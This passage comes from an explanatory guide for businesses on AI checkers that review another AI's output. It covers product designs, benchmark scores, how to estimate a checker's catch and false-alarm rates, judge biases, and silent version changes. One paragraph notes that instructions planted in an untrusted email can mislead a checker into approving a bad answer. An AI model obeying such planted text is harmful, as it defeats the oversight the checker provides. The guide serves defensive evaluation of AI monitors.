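A firm with a small testing budget should therefore spend part of it on trials that don't depend on hostile wording. The tester signs in as an ordinary user and asks the assistant to send a harmless code through each channel that the firm believes is closed. If the software outside the model blocks the attempt, it should do the same when the request comes from a stranger's email. If the code gets out, the firm has found an open channel without having to write a convincing attack. A refusal by the model doesn't show that the channel is closed,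 so the tester has to confirm that the outside software blocked the attempt.

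## Deciding when one AI should check another

Closing every outward channel does not stop a firm from acting on a wrong summary, such as one that gives a contract's notice period as 60 days when it is 30. Catching that mistake requires checking the summary itself. Vendors increasingly offer a second AI to do this. This can improve the output but adds its own risks, and for many outputs simple arithmetic or a database lookup works better.

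### Five kinds of checker

Checkers in business software differ mainly in what they read and in what happens when they find a problem. Several examples below come from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, safeguards that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells to firms building their own AI applications.

| Checker | What it reads | What it produces | After a flag | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking classifier | One message or answer | A category, such as "harmful" | Software blocks the text | Content filters in Bedrock Guardrails |
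| Source test | An answer and the documents behind it | A verdict on whether the documents support the answer | Software withholds the answer or requests a new one | Contextual grounding checks in Bedrock Guardrails |
| Reviewer | A draft and the user's request | A new draft, or a list of concerns | The new draft replaces the old one, or the writer responds to the list | Critique in Microsoft's Researcher; GitHub's Rubber Duck |
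| Judge | One answer to grade, or several to compare | A grade or a comparison | The user decides what to believe | Council in Researcher |
| Panel | The same material, once per member | Votes, or several sets of findings | Software counts the votes or merges the findings | Automated Reasoning checks in Bedrock Guardrails; GitHub's code review |

AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* lists content filters and grounding checks as separate safeguards, and a firm may well need both. A content filter would pass the wrong notice period because "60 days" is not offensive or dangerous. A grounding check could catch the error by comparing the summary with the contract, but it would pass a summary that left out the renewal clause because it checks only what the summary says.

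Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* describes Rubber Duck, a reviewer that only comments. It gives a programmer's AI assistant a short list of concerns from another supplier's model. When Claude does the work, GPT-5.4 reviews it. Critique rewrites the draft instead, which saves the user effort but can turn a correct sentence into a wrong one. A list of concerns leaves the original in place, so it suits work that a knowledgeable person will read anyway.

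A panel of AI reviewers can combine its members' findings or put them to a vote. The Max tier of GitHub's code review runs eight AI reviewers on a proposed change and combines their findings, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). A panel that reports every member's findings will catch more errors than one that requires a majority, but it will also raise more false alarms. A firm shouldn't assume that it has the eight reviewers, because GitHub made a different tier, Balanced, the default in October (*Copilot code review*, GitHub, 2026).

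Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks combine a vote among language models with a fixed rule. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a company grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months' service. An assistant tells a full-time employee with 18 months' service that she qualifies. Several language models separately translate this exchange into logic: full-time, 18 months, eligible. The company chooses what share of the models must agree on the translation. If three out of four agreed, the translation would pass a threshold of 50% but not one of 90%.

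A solver, an ordinary program that works through logical statements, then compares the translation with the company's rule. AWS advises showing users the answers that the solver finds valid and blocking or rewriting those that break the rule. If an answer depends on a fact nobody has mentioned, the assistant can ask for it.

The solver's logic is sound, so mistakes come from the translation or from the rule itself. A "valid" result covers only what the models translated. In AWS's example, the claim that a student may hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note could be found valid if the policy has no way to record that the note is fake.

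### How Critique and Council work

Both features belong to Researcher, Copilot's report-writing agent. Microsoft's launch post, by gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, explains how they work. Critique takes four steps:

1. The user picks Critique from a menu and enters a question.
2. GPT plans the research, searches in several rounds and writes a draft.
3. Claude reviews the draft, looking at whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole question, and whether each key claim has a precise citation.
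4. Claude writes an improved version, which goes to the user.

Microsoft says this doesn't turn the reviewer into "a second author". But Claude produces the final text, and the post mentions no further check on its changes. The post is also unclear about whether Claude opens the cited documents or only confirms that the citations are there. If it only checks for citations, the 60-day notice period would pass the review as long as a link to the right contract appeared beside it.

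Council doesn't combine the two models' work:

1. The user picks Model Council and enters a question.
2. GPT and Claude research it separately, at the same time, and each writes a full report.
3. A judge model compares the reports and writes a cover letter on where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them found.
4. The user receives both reports and the letter.

The judge can show where two reports disagree, but not which one is right. If one report puts a market at €2 billion and the other at €5 billion, the user knows where to start checking. Even when both give €2 billion, the figure may be wrong because both reports may be based on the same mistaken web page.

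Critique and Council are still previews, and Microsoft's help pages limit both to customers in the Frontier programme. In August, Microsoft (2026) still listed Critique as "in development" and had moved its planned general release from July to December.

The default has changed too. At launch, Critique ran whenever a user left the menu on "Auto". Microsoft revised its notice to administrators on 29 April, and Critique now runs only when the user selects it. "Auto" remains in Copilot, but *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes it as choosing a suitable model and level of effort for each task, which does not guarantee that a second model will check the result. A firm that wrote its staff guidance in March may therefore believe that Claude reviews every report, when it now reviews very few.

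Microsoft names the models in Critique only as GPT and Claude, without versions. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol reached Word, Excel, Chat and several other parts of Copilot in September, but it doesn't list Researcher. Critique may now use different versions from the ones Microsoft tested in March.

### What the 13.8% gain measures

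Microsoft announced at launch that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. The baseline in the launch post is a competing product, Perplexity Deep Research. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes the sentence, which most readers would take as a comparison with Researcher's own earlier score.

That product had scored 50.4 out of 100. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points more, or 57.4, and

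7.0 ÷ 50.4 ≈ 13.9%.

The gain is 7.0 points, or about 14% of a competitor's score. Microsoft reports a standard error of 1.90 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 to 11 points.

The launch post also compares Critique with the earlier, single-model Researcher, which is better evidence of a reviewer's value. Scores rose by 3.33 for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. If Microsoft scored each out of 100, as in the original benchmark, the reviewer added about 3 points overall. More than half of the lead over Perplexity would then come from Researcher itself. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not in academic questions or in searches for hard-to-find facts.

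*DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity's product, with each report marked against about 39 criteria, roughly half of them factual. Perplexity built the benchmark with The LLM Data Company, whose experts helped write the criteria. Perplexity's own product wins the test, which warrants some suspicion, but the choice of tasks probably made the test harder for it. The researchers started from requests where users had disliked the product's answer, and sent tasks back for revision if the product scored above 90%.

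The grader was itself a language model. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges that Zhong and colleagues tried. They had each judge mark the same systems:

| Judge | Perplexity's product (on Opus 4.6) | Google's product | OpenAI's product (on o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.4 | 37.8 | 31.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 70.5 | 59.0 | 52.1 |
| Sonnet-4.5 | 75.5 | 61.4 | 49.4 |

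The judges' scores for Perplexity's product differed by up to 25 points, but all the judges ranked these systems in the same order. A system's lead under one judge is therefore more informative than its score. The lead still calls for some caution here because the judge and Researcher's drafting model both came from OpenAI, while Perplexity's product ran on Claude.

Later scores look much higher. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4, but Anthropic ran that test with one of its own models as the judge. The same leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4 under one judge and 58.8 under another, so the 86.4 isn't comparable with Microsoft's 57.4.

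The result gives a firm deciding whether to use Critique decent evidence that a second model makes reports somewhat better on average. It doesn't show how many of GPT's errors Claude caught or how many new ones it introduced. The tasks also don't involve a firm's own emails and contracts.

The launch post gives no benchmark score for Council. The nearest evidence comes from *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which three models answered the DRACO questions without web access. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, analysed the three answers and wrote a combined one from that analysis. DeepSeek Flash, which had written none of the answers, marked them all. The combined answers scored 6.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's and 8.3 above Gemini 3.8 Flash's, but only 0.5 above Claude Opus 5's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

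A firm that already knew Claude was the best of the three models would have gained nothing measurable by making five model calls instead of one. If the firm didn't know which was best, using the council would have avoided the risk of picking one of the two weaker models.

Combining the answers also lost material. When only one of the three models met a marking criterion, the combined answer met it just 51% of the time. Microsoft's Council avoids this by keeping both reports whole, though someone who reads only the cover letter may miss as much.

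### What a checker adds to the risk

Adding a checker gives another AI access to the firm's data. To verify the notice period in a contract summary, the checker needs the contract as well as the summary, so the firm has to ask how long the checker's supplier keeps both. If the checker comes from a different company than the writer, as Claude does in Critique, the firm also takes on another supplier. Using the same company for both avoids adding a supplier, but two models from one company may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

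A checker that reads the same untrusted text as the writer is exposed to the same attacks. If it opens a stranger's email to verify a report, instructions in the email can mislead it or cause it to approve a bad answer. Hiding the email from the checker reduces this risk but also prevents it from checking the report against the email. It seems better to let the checker read what it needs but not let it send messages, change records or load web addresses.

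False reassurance is harder to control. Suppose staff receive 1,000 contract summaries, 50 of them wrong, and always spot the error when they open the contract. The firm then adds an AI checker that catches 60% of the errors, and staff, knowing each summary has been checked, open only one contract in ten. If they choose those contracts at random, they will miss about 18 of the 20 errors that the checker missed.

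| Contracts staff opened before | Errors missed before | Errors missed with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 18 |
| 80% | 10 | 18 |

The checker leaves 20 errors and staff catch two of them, so the careless firm ends up with fewer errors than before, while the careful one ends up with more. These numbers are invented, but a firm can find its own by counting how often people open the source document before and after it turns the checker on.

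Polished writing adds to the problem. In the DRACO results, Perplexity's best system scored 90.3 for presentation and 67.9 for factual accuracy under the main judge. According to a Harvard article on the benchmark, non-specialists find errors hardest to detect in this kind of well-structured text. Critique raised presentation scores slightly more than accuracy scores, so review may improve a report's credibility more than its accuracy.

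### A rule, a record, a person or an AI

An AI checker is worth these risks only where no more certain check would work. If a program can compute the right answer, the firm should use a fixed rule. If it can't, but a trusted record contains the answer, software should compare the output with that record. AWS similarly tells customers to use ordinary code, rather than its own product, to check whether a password meets the requirements.

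Where neither works, the firm has to choose between a person and an AI as the checker. A person is better suited to rare decisions where a mistake would be serious, because the firm can spare the time and the reviewer is likely to stay attentive. An AI is better suited to large volumes of work where the firm can reverse mistakes.

When work is both frequent and hard to reverse, such as paying thousands of suppliers, the firm should change the process first, perhaps by holding each payment for a day or sending every payment above a limit to a person.

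An ordinary program should check an **invoice total** with a fixed rule. An AI may have to read the figures from a scanned page, but the program can then multiply quantities by prices, add the tax and compare the result with the total. This also catches most misread digits, because a wrong digit usually makes the two totals differ. Correct arithmetic doesn't prove that the firm owes the money, so software should also compare the prices with the purchase order, the quantities with the delivery record and the account number with the one on file. If the account number has changed, a person should call the supplier on a phone number the firm already had.

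A contract summary can be worded in many ways, but parts of it are either right or wrong. If the firm keeps notice periods and renewal dates in a database, ordinary software can check the summary against it. A second AI can take the remaining statements one at a time and look for the clause that supports each. To catch omissions, the firm can give this checker a list of subjects every summary must cover, such as renewal, liability and termination.

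How far to trust the result depends on how the summary will be used. An employee who only wants to know which of 30 contracts to open can rely on the AI check. Before the firm cancels a contract or lets one renew, somebody should read the clause itself, which takes a few minutes and may save a year's fees.

A reply to a customer usually needs several kinds of checks. The delivery date and refund amount should come from the order record, and a fixed rule can decide whether the customer is still within the return period. An AI can check whether the reply answers the question and whether it promises anything the firm doesn't offer. A reply that offers compensation or admits fault should go to a person, because a second email may not undo the offer or admission.

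If a help desk sends 2,000 replies a day and staff spend two minutes reading each one, the reading takes 67 hours a day, the work of about nine full-time employees. If an AI checker flags 2% of the replies and staff read only those, they have 40 to read, which takes 80 minutes. The other 1,960 go out with only the checker's approval, and the firm can't judge whether that is acceptable until it knows how many wrong replies the checker misses.

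## Measuring how often the AI checker is right

To find out how many wrong replies an AI checker misses, people have to read some of the replies it passed. The checker's catch rate is the share of wrong replies it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct replies it flags. A single accuracy figure can't replace these two rates, because most replies are correct.

### What a flag is worth

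Suppose a firm's AI writes 10,000 contract summaries a month and 5% of them are wrong. The checker flags 80% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Right | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags, or about 30%, are correct. The checker flags four fifths of the wrong summaries and only a tenth of the right ones, but most of its flags are incorrect because there are 19 right summaries for every wrong one. With the same checker, about 7% of flags would be correct if 1% of summaries were wrong, and 67% if 20% were wrong.

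The checker still saves a lot of work. If staff spend two minutes on each summary and recognise every error they see, they would find 400 errors in 45 hours by reading only the flagged summaries, compared with 500 errors in 333 hours by reading them all. Of the summaries the checker passes, 1.2% are wrong, compared with 5% of all summaries. Whether the firm can accept 100 missed errors a month depends on how much harm they do.

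The checker's verdict is right for 89.5% of the summaries. A checker that passed every summary would be right for 95%, so a vendor that quotes only accuracy tells the customer very little about how useful the checker is.

The flag rate is also a bad estimate of the error rate. Here it is 13.5%, and a manager who took it at face value would think errors were almost three times as common as they are. With this checker,

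flag rate = 10% + 0.7 × error rate,

which matches the true error rate only when a third of the summaries are wrong. Above that, the flag rate is too low. It also mutes changes: if errors double from 5% to 10%, the flag rate rises only from 13.5% to 17%.

### Correcting the count

If the firm knows both rates, it can work backwards from the flags to the errors. The checker passes most of the right outputs and a few of the wrong ones, so

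share passed = share correct × (1 − false alarm rate) + share wrong × (1 − catch rate).

Since the share wrong is 1 minus the share correct, rearranging gives

share correct = (share passed + catch rate − 1) / (catch rate − false alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.865 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.95, the true figure. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI checkers and works out how uncertain the result is.

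The uncertainty arises because nobody knows the two rates in advance. People have to label a sample of outputs as right or wrong, and the firm compares their labels with the checker's verdicts. Suppose staff label 200 summaries picked at random and find 10 wrong and 190 right, and the checker had flagged 8 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. This gives exactly 80% and 10%, but from small numbers. The approximate 95% margin of error on the corrected share is

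1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + w²c(1 − c)/m₁ + r²f(1 − f)/m₂ ] / (c − f),

where p is the share passed out of n outputs, r and w are the estimated shares right and wrong, c and f are the catch and false alarm rates, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wrong and right outputs in the labelled sample. For the example, it comes to about 6 percentage points. With the adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for small samples, the interval runs from 88% to 100% correct, so the true error rate could be anything from zero to 12%.

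The firm could have got a more precise estimate from the same 200 labels by ignoring the checker and counting the errors. Ten errors in 200 random summaries gives an error rate of 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%, which is half as wide. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected count beats hand-labelling alone. At a 5% error rate, the checker would need a catch rate of about 96% with a false alarm rate of 4%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

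A better way to combine the hand count with the checker's verdicts is a method called PPI++, which starts from the hand count and adjusts it slightly if the checker's flag rate for the whole month differs from its flag rate in the sample. In the example, this would narrow the hand count's margin of error from about 3.0 points to 2.7. The checker's 10,000 verdicts would therefore help about as much as 50 more human labels, so they can't replace having people read the summaries.

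The correction is more useful in later months, when the firm has new verdicts but no new labels. If the flag rate rises to 17%, the formula gives (0.83 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.90, so the error rate has doubled to 10%, while the old hand count would still show 5%. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the error rate changes, provided the catch rate and false alarm rate stay the same. A change in the error rate is also easier to measure than its level, because the same calibration mistake affects both months and much of it cancels out.

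The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, so it becomes unstable when they are close together. An error of one percentage point in the share passed shifts the answer by 1.4 points when the rates are 80% and 10%, but by 10 points when they are 30% and 20%. If the rates are equal, the checker flags right and wrong outputs equally often, and no formula can recover anything from its verdicts. An estimate above 100% or below zero is a sign of a problem, which software hides if it trims the estimate to fit the scale without warning.

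*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of labels by estimating the error rate and the checker's rates together, while limiting the checker's rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. In tests, the basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treated confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest. The method helps a firm that has 100 labels and can't get more, but getting more is usually better.

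### Finding enough wrong outputs

The catch rate is the least precise estimate from the sample of 200, and for many firms it is the most important. If the checker catches 8 out of 10 errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. To narrow the margin of error to plus or minus 8 points, staff need about 100 wrong summaries, which means reading about 2,000 summaries at a 5% error rate.

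Staff should spend most of their reading on outputs the checker passed, even though errors are more common among those it flagged. Suppose they read 100 flagged and 100 passed summaries, and find 30 errors in the flagged sample and 1 in the passed sample. The checker caught 30 of these 31 errors, or 97%, but this overstates its catch rate because it passed more than six times as many summaries as it flagged. Scaled up to the full month, the results suggest 405 caught errors and about 87 missed ones, for a catch rate of about 82%. Even that estimate depends on a single missed error. Finding 1 error in 100 passed summaries is consistent with anything from roughly 15 to 470 missed errors a month, and so with a catch rate from 46% to 96%.

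If staff read 300 summaries that the checker passed and find no errors, the error rate among passed summaries could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper bound), or about 87 missed errors a month.

An easier way to get wrong outputs is to alter correct summaries by changing a notice period, dropping a renewal clause or swapping the two parties' obligations. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that generates such altered versions automatically and lets a person accept or reject each one. Planted errors may be easier to catch than a language model's own errors, because the model's errors tend to sound plausible. The firm should report the catch rate for each kind separately and rely on the lower one until it has collected more of the model's own errors.

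### Why one calibration may not serve two writers

Labelling is expensive, so a firm with two AI writers will want to measure the checker's error rates on one writer's output and use them for both. This can make the worse writer appear better.

Suppose writer A from the example gets 5% of its summaries wrong. Writer B gets 10% wrong, but its mistakes are more polished, so the checker catches only half of them. The checker also raises false alarms on 8% of B's right summaries. It therefore flags 12.2% of B's summaries, compared with 13.5% of A's. Correcting B's count with the checker's rates for A gives (0.878 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.969, or about 3% wrong, which makes B look better than A. Using the checker's rates for B gives (0.878 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.42 = 0.90, which matches B's actual error rate of 10%.

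Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening with real models. Two AI judges marked exam answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. In biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. For both judges, the gap between catch rate and false alarm rate was about 0.3 smaller on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's.

| Method, biology questions | Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as judge | Gemma's lead with Gemma 4 31B as judge |
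|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw count | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction. Its confidence intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident of the wrong winner. Separate calibrations avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were about 100 points wide. PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the lead by a factor of about three.

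In mathematics, the judges' rates looked similar enough for the two models that sharing one correction between them seemed defensible. But the shared correction put Gemma clearly behind, by 6 to 9 points, when the models were practically level. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between the two rates for each writer, and making weaker claims when the gap is small or differs between writers. Results from two subjects and two fairly small models can't show how often the problem occurs in business software. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the subject, and it applies equally when a vendor replaces the writer and keeps the same checker.

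### Kappa, and a gap that is partly about ties

Research on AI judges often reports agreement with people, either as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the worked example, the checker and a perfect human reader agree on 89.5% of summaries. If each still marked the same number of summaries as wrong but picked them at random, they would agree on 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865, or about 83%. Kappa is therefore (0.895 − 0.829) / 0.171, or about 0.39, compared with zero for the checker that passes everything.

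Kappa has its own weakness because it depends on how common errors are. The same checker would have a kappa of about 0.65 if 20% of the summaries were wrong. If a firm's kappa differs from a published one, the only reason may be that errors were more common in one set of data than in the other.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, about 541,000 judgments collected in March and April 2026. It covers 21 AI judges from nine suppliers, tested on three benchmarks. In each test, a judge chose between two answers.

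| Benchmark | Pairs | Labels record | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts' preferences, including ties | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer people chose | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Of the three benchmarks, JudgeBench is probably the closest to checking a notice period, because its labels record correctness. The judges also differed most on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a product that leaves reasoning on may do better.

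The paper's main result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, which the paper attributes to chance agreement. But it calculates raw agreement only on pairs where the human expert picked a winner, while its explanation of kappa uses three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie) and a chance level of about one third.

Roughly half of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement (84.9%) and its kappa (0.511) comes from leaving ties out of the raw figure. If both figures covered the same pairs, chance agreement would have to be 69%, well above the one third expected with ties or the half expected without them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all pairs. Leaving out ties then accounts for roughly 17 points of the 33.8-point gap, and the correction for chance accounts for about 16.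 If chance agreement is really 40%, because judges seldom call a tie, leaving out ties accounts for about 14 points.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reported agreement separately with ties included, where chance agreement is 33%, and with ties excluded, where it is 50%. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on 81%. Some of the low kappa on MT-Bench must therefore reflect disagreement among the experts, which no judge could remove.

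When a vendor quotes an agreement figure, it is better for a customer to ask which cases the figure leaves out, and how well two people agree on the same material, than to subtract 35 points every time. The gap can be smaller than that, because on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, it averages about 10 points.

### Consistent and still biased

Asking an AI checker the same question several times shows whether its answers are consistent, but not whether they are correct. A checker that always picked the first answer it read would be consistent but useless, because its choice wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers.

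Norman and colleagues measured this preference by showing each pair in both orders and recording how far the first position's share of wins strayed from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which favoured one position 69% of the time. Yet Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability but had a position bias of 12.5 points.

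A low average position bias can also hide inconsistent verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points, but it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. It presumably favoured the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, which cancelled out in the average. The share of verdicts that change is therefore more useful to a firm than the average bias. A firm can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as no verdict. This applies to any product in which a model compares two reports, such as Microsoft's Council.

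Checkers that grade one output at a time can't favor whichever answer comes first, but layout, wording and length can still sway them. Dev and colleagues changed each of these without changing the meaning, and found that none of the four checkers they tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. Layout changes, such as extra blank lines, often reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. Most of these tests used only ten samples, so the results are a poor basis for choosing between checkers, but they do give businesses good reason to run the same tests on their own.

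The evidence conflicts on whether an answer's length biases the AI judge. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's preference, and suggest that the problem has shrunk since 2023. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of about 0.13 for recent MiniMax models and 0.55 for a very small Qwen model. The two studies used different measures, and padded answers differ from longer answers in ordinary use. A firm whose AI writes long-winded summaries should test its checker for length bias.

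### When the vendor replaces the checker

The measurements so far apply only to one version of one model, and vendors replace models without asking their customers. A newer checker may not be better. Yang and colleagues compared neighbouring versions in two model families on four datasets, making 18 comparisons. Only two showed a statistically significant gain after correction for the number of tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen model and the next size up. No new MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before it.

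An unchanged average can still conceal many changed verdicts. If a new version corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy stays the same while 100 outputs get different treatment. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the old and new versions of several judges the same research proposals to score, and found three kinds of change:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, mostly without reordering the proposals. A firm can deal with this by recalibrating.
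- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No single adjustment fixes that, so the firm has to score the outputs again or keep the old version.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, while still writing a sensible, specific comment on each. The firm should not use such a version for scoring at all.

The Mistral failure is the most worrying because anyone who read the comments would have thought the judge was working. The failure was specific to the task, since the same version could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made the judge stricter, and in the larger of two tests a third of the proposals crossed the cut-off. A vendor's own test of a new version, run on different material, might not reveal any of this.

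The firm also has to tell whether the checker or the writer has changed. In the worked example, a rise in the flag rate from 13.5% to 17% could mean that the writer's errors have doubled, or that the checker's false alarm rate has risen from 10% to 13.7% and the writer is no worse. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by having the current checker repeatedly re-mark a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the marks must come from the checker. Li's method detected an unannounced swap of the checker's model in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the writer.

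A fixed test set can't detect a change in the material a checker receives. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a checker's agreement with people can fall while its model stays the same, because different cases start arriving. A checker tested on supply contracts may do badly when the firm starts using it on leases, so the firm needs fresh samples to detect the change. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a judge in commercial use whose operators have people label about 300 outputs a week, drawn from every type of verdict and weighted towards new items. The judge stayed within the range of the human raters throughout the trial, but the weekly reading repeatedly turned up kinds of mistake that the agreement scores didn't show.

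From these results a workable rule for retesting follows.

| What has changed | What to test |
|---|---|
| The checker's model, instructions or settings | The fixed set, before relying on the new version |
| The writer's model | A fresh labelled sample of the new writer's outputs |
| The kind of document or customer | A fresh labelled sample of the new material |
| Nothing that the vendor has announced | The fixed set every month, and a small fresh sample |

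The firm should compare the old and new versions' verdicts on each output. Suppose the fixed set contains 100 wrong summaries, of which the old version caught 80. The new version misses 12 of those and catches 3 that the old one missed, for a total of 71. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur only about 4% of the time. If the firm instead treated 80 and 71 as results from two separate samples, it would calculate a probability of about 14% and might dismiss a real decline. To compare verdicts this way, the firm must save the old ones before the update, because it usually can't get the old version back.

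Frequent testing creates false alarms. Li simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, and the test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A firm should either test on fixed dates and repeat a borderline result before acting on it, or use a method like Li's that allows for constant checking.

All this assumes that the firm can give the checker outputs it has chosen. Microsoft's Critique doesn't allow this, so the firm would have to plant facts in test documents and compare the finished reports with those facts. This test would measure the writer and checker together.

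### A short validation procedure

1. Write down what counts as a wrong output, with examples. Have two people label the same 50 outputs separately. If they often disagree, fix the definition before testing any AI.
2. Draw 300 recent outputs at random for each writer, and label them without looking at the checker's verdicts.
3. Add about 100 outputs with planted errors, of the kinds that would cost the firm most.
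4. Decide in advance how many missed errors and false alarms a month the firm can accept.
5. Run the checker three times on everything. Work out the catch rate and false alarm rate with their intervals, keeping natural and planted errors apart.
6. Change the layout, wording and length of some outputs and run them again. If the checker compares answers, swap their order.
7. Save the labelled outputs and the verdicts as the fixed set, record the model version if the vendor discloses it, and don't use this set to improve the checker's instructions.

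For one writer, the labelling in step 2 takes about ten hours at two minutes an output. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, it will yield only about 15 natural errors, so the first estimate of the catch rate will be rough. Monthly samples of 100 outputs would bring the total to about 75 errors after a year, provided that neither the writer nor the checker changes during that time.

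## Measuring whether the checker repeats the writer's mistakes

If the checker in the worked example catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of the writer's own errors, it lets through 300 of the month's 500 wrong summaries instead of the 100 expected from the planted-error rate. Of the summaries it passes, 3.4% are then wrong instead of 1.2%.

A gap like this can arise when the writer and the checker make mistakes on the same passages. Suppose a contract sets a notice period of 60 days, and an amendment 40 pages later cuts it to 30. A writer that misses the amendment reports 60 days. A checker that also misses it finds "60 days" in the contract and passes the summary. If a tester changes the figure in the summary to 90 days, the same checker flags the error, because 90 appears nowhere in the contract.

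So the firm has to measure the catch rate on errors the writer really made, and a small sample is enough to detect a gap this wide. A checker with a 40% catch rate will catch about six of 15 natural errors. If its true rate were 80%, it would catch six or fewer in under one in a thousand such samples. Fifteen errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since six out of 15 is consistent with anything from about 16% to 68%, but they are enough to show that the figure from planted errors is far too high.

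### Different companies, same wrong answers

Buying the checker from a different company than the writer may prevent fewer shared mistakes than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

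Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. In the most unusual case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection. A firm that chose those two for their different brands would still have got the same mistakes from both.

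Some of this agreement may not reflect a shared weakness. Exam questions usually include one tempting wrong answer, so people would also agree on wrong answers more than 33% of the time. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate, which would measure how often a checker errs when the writer does.

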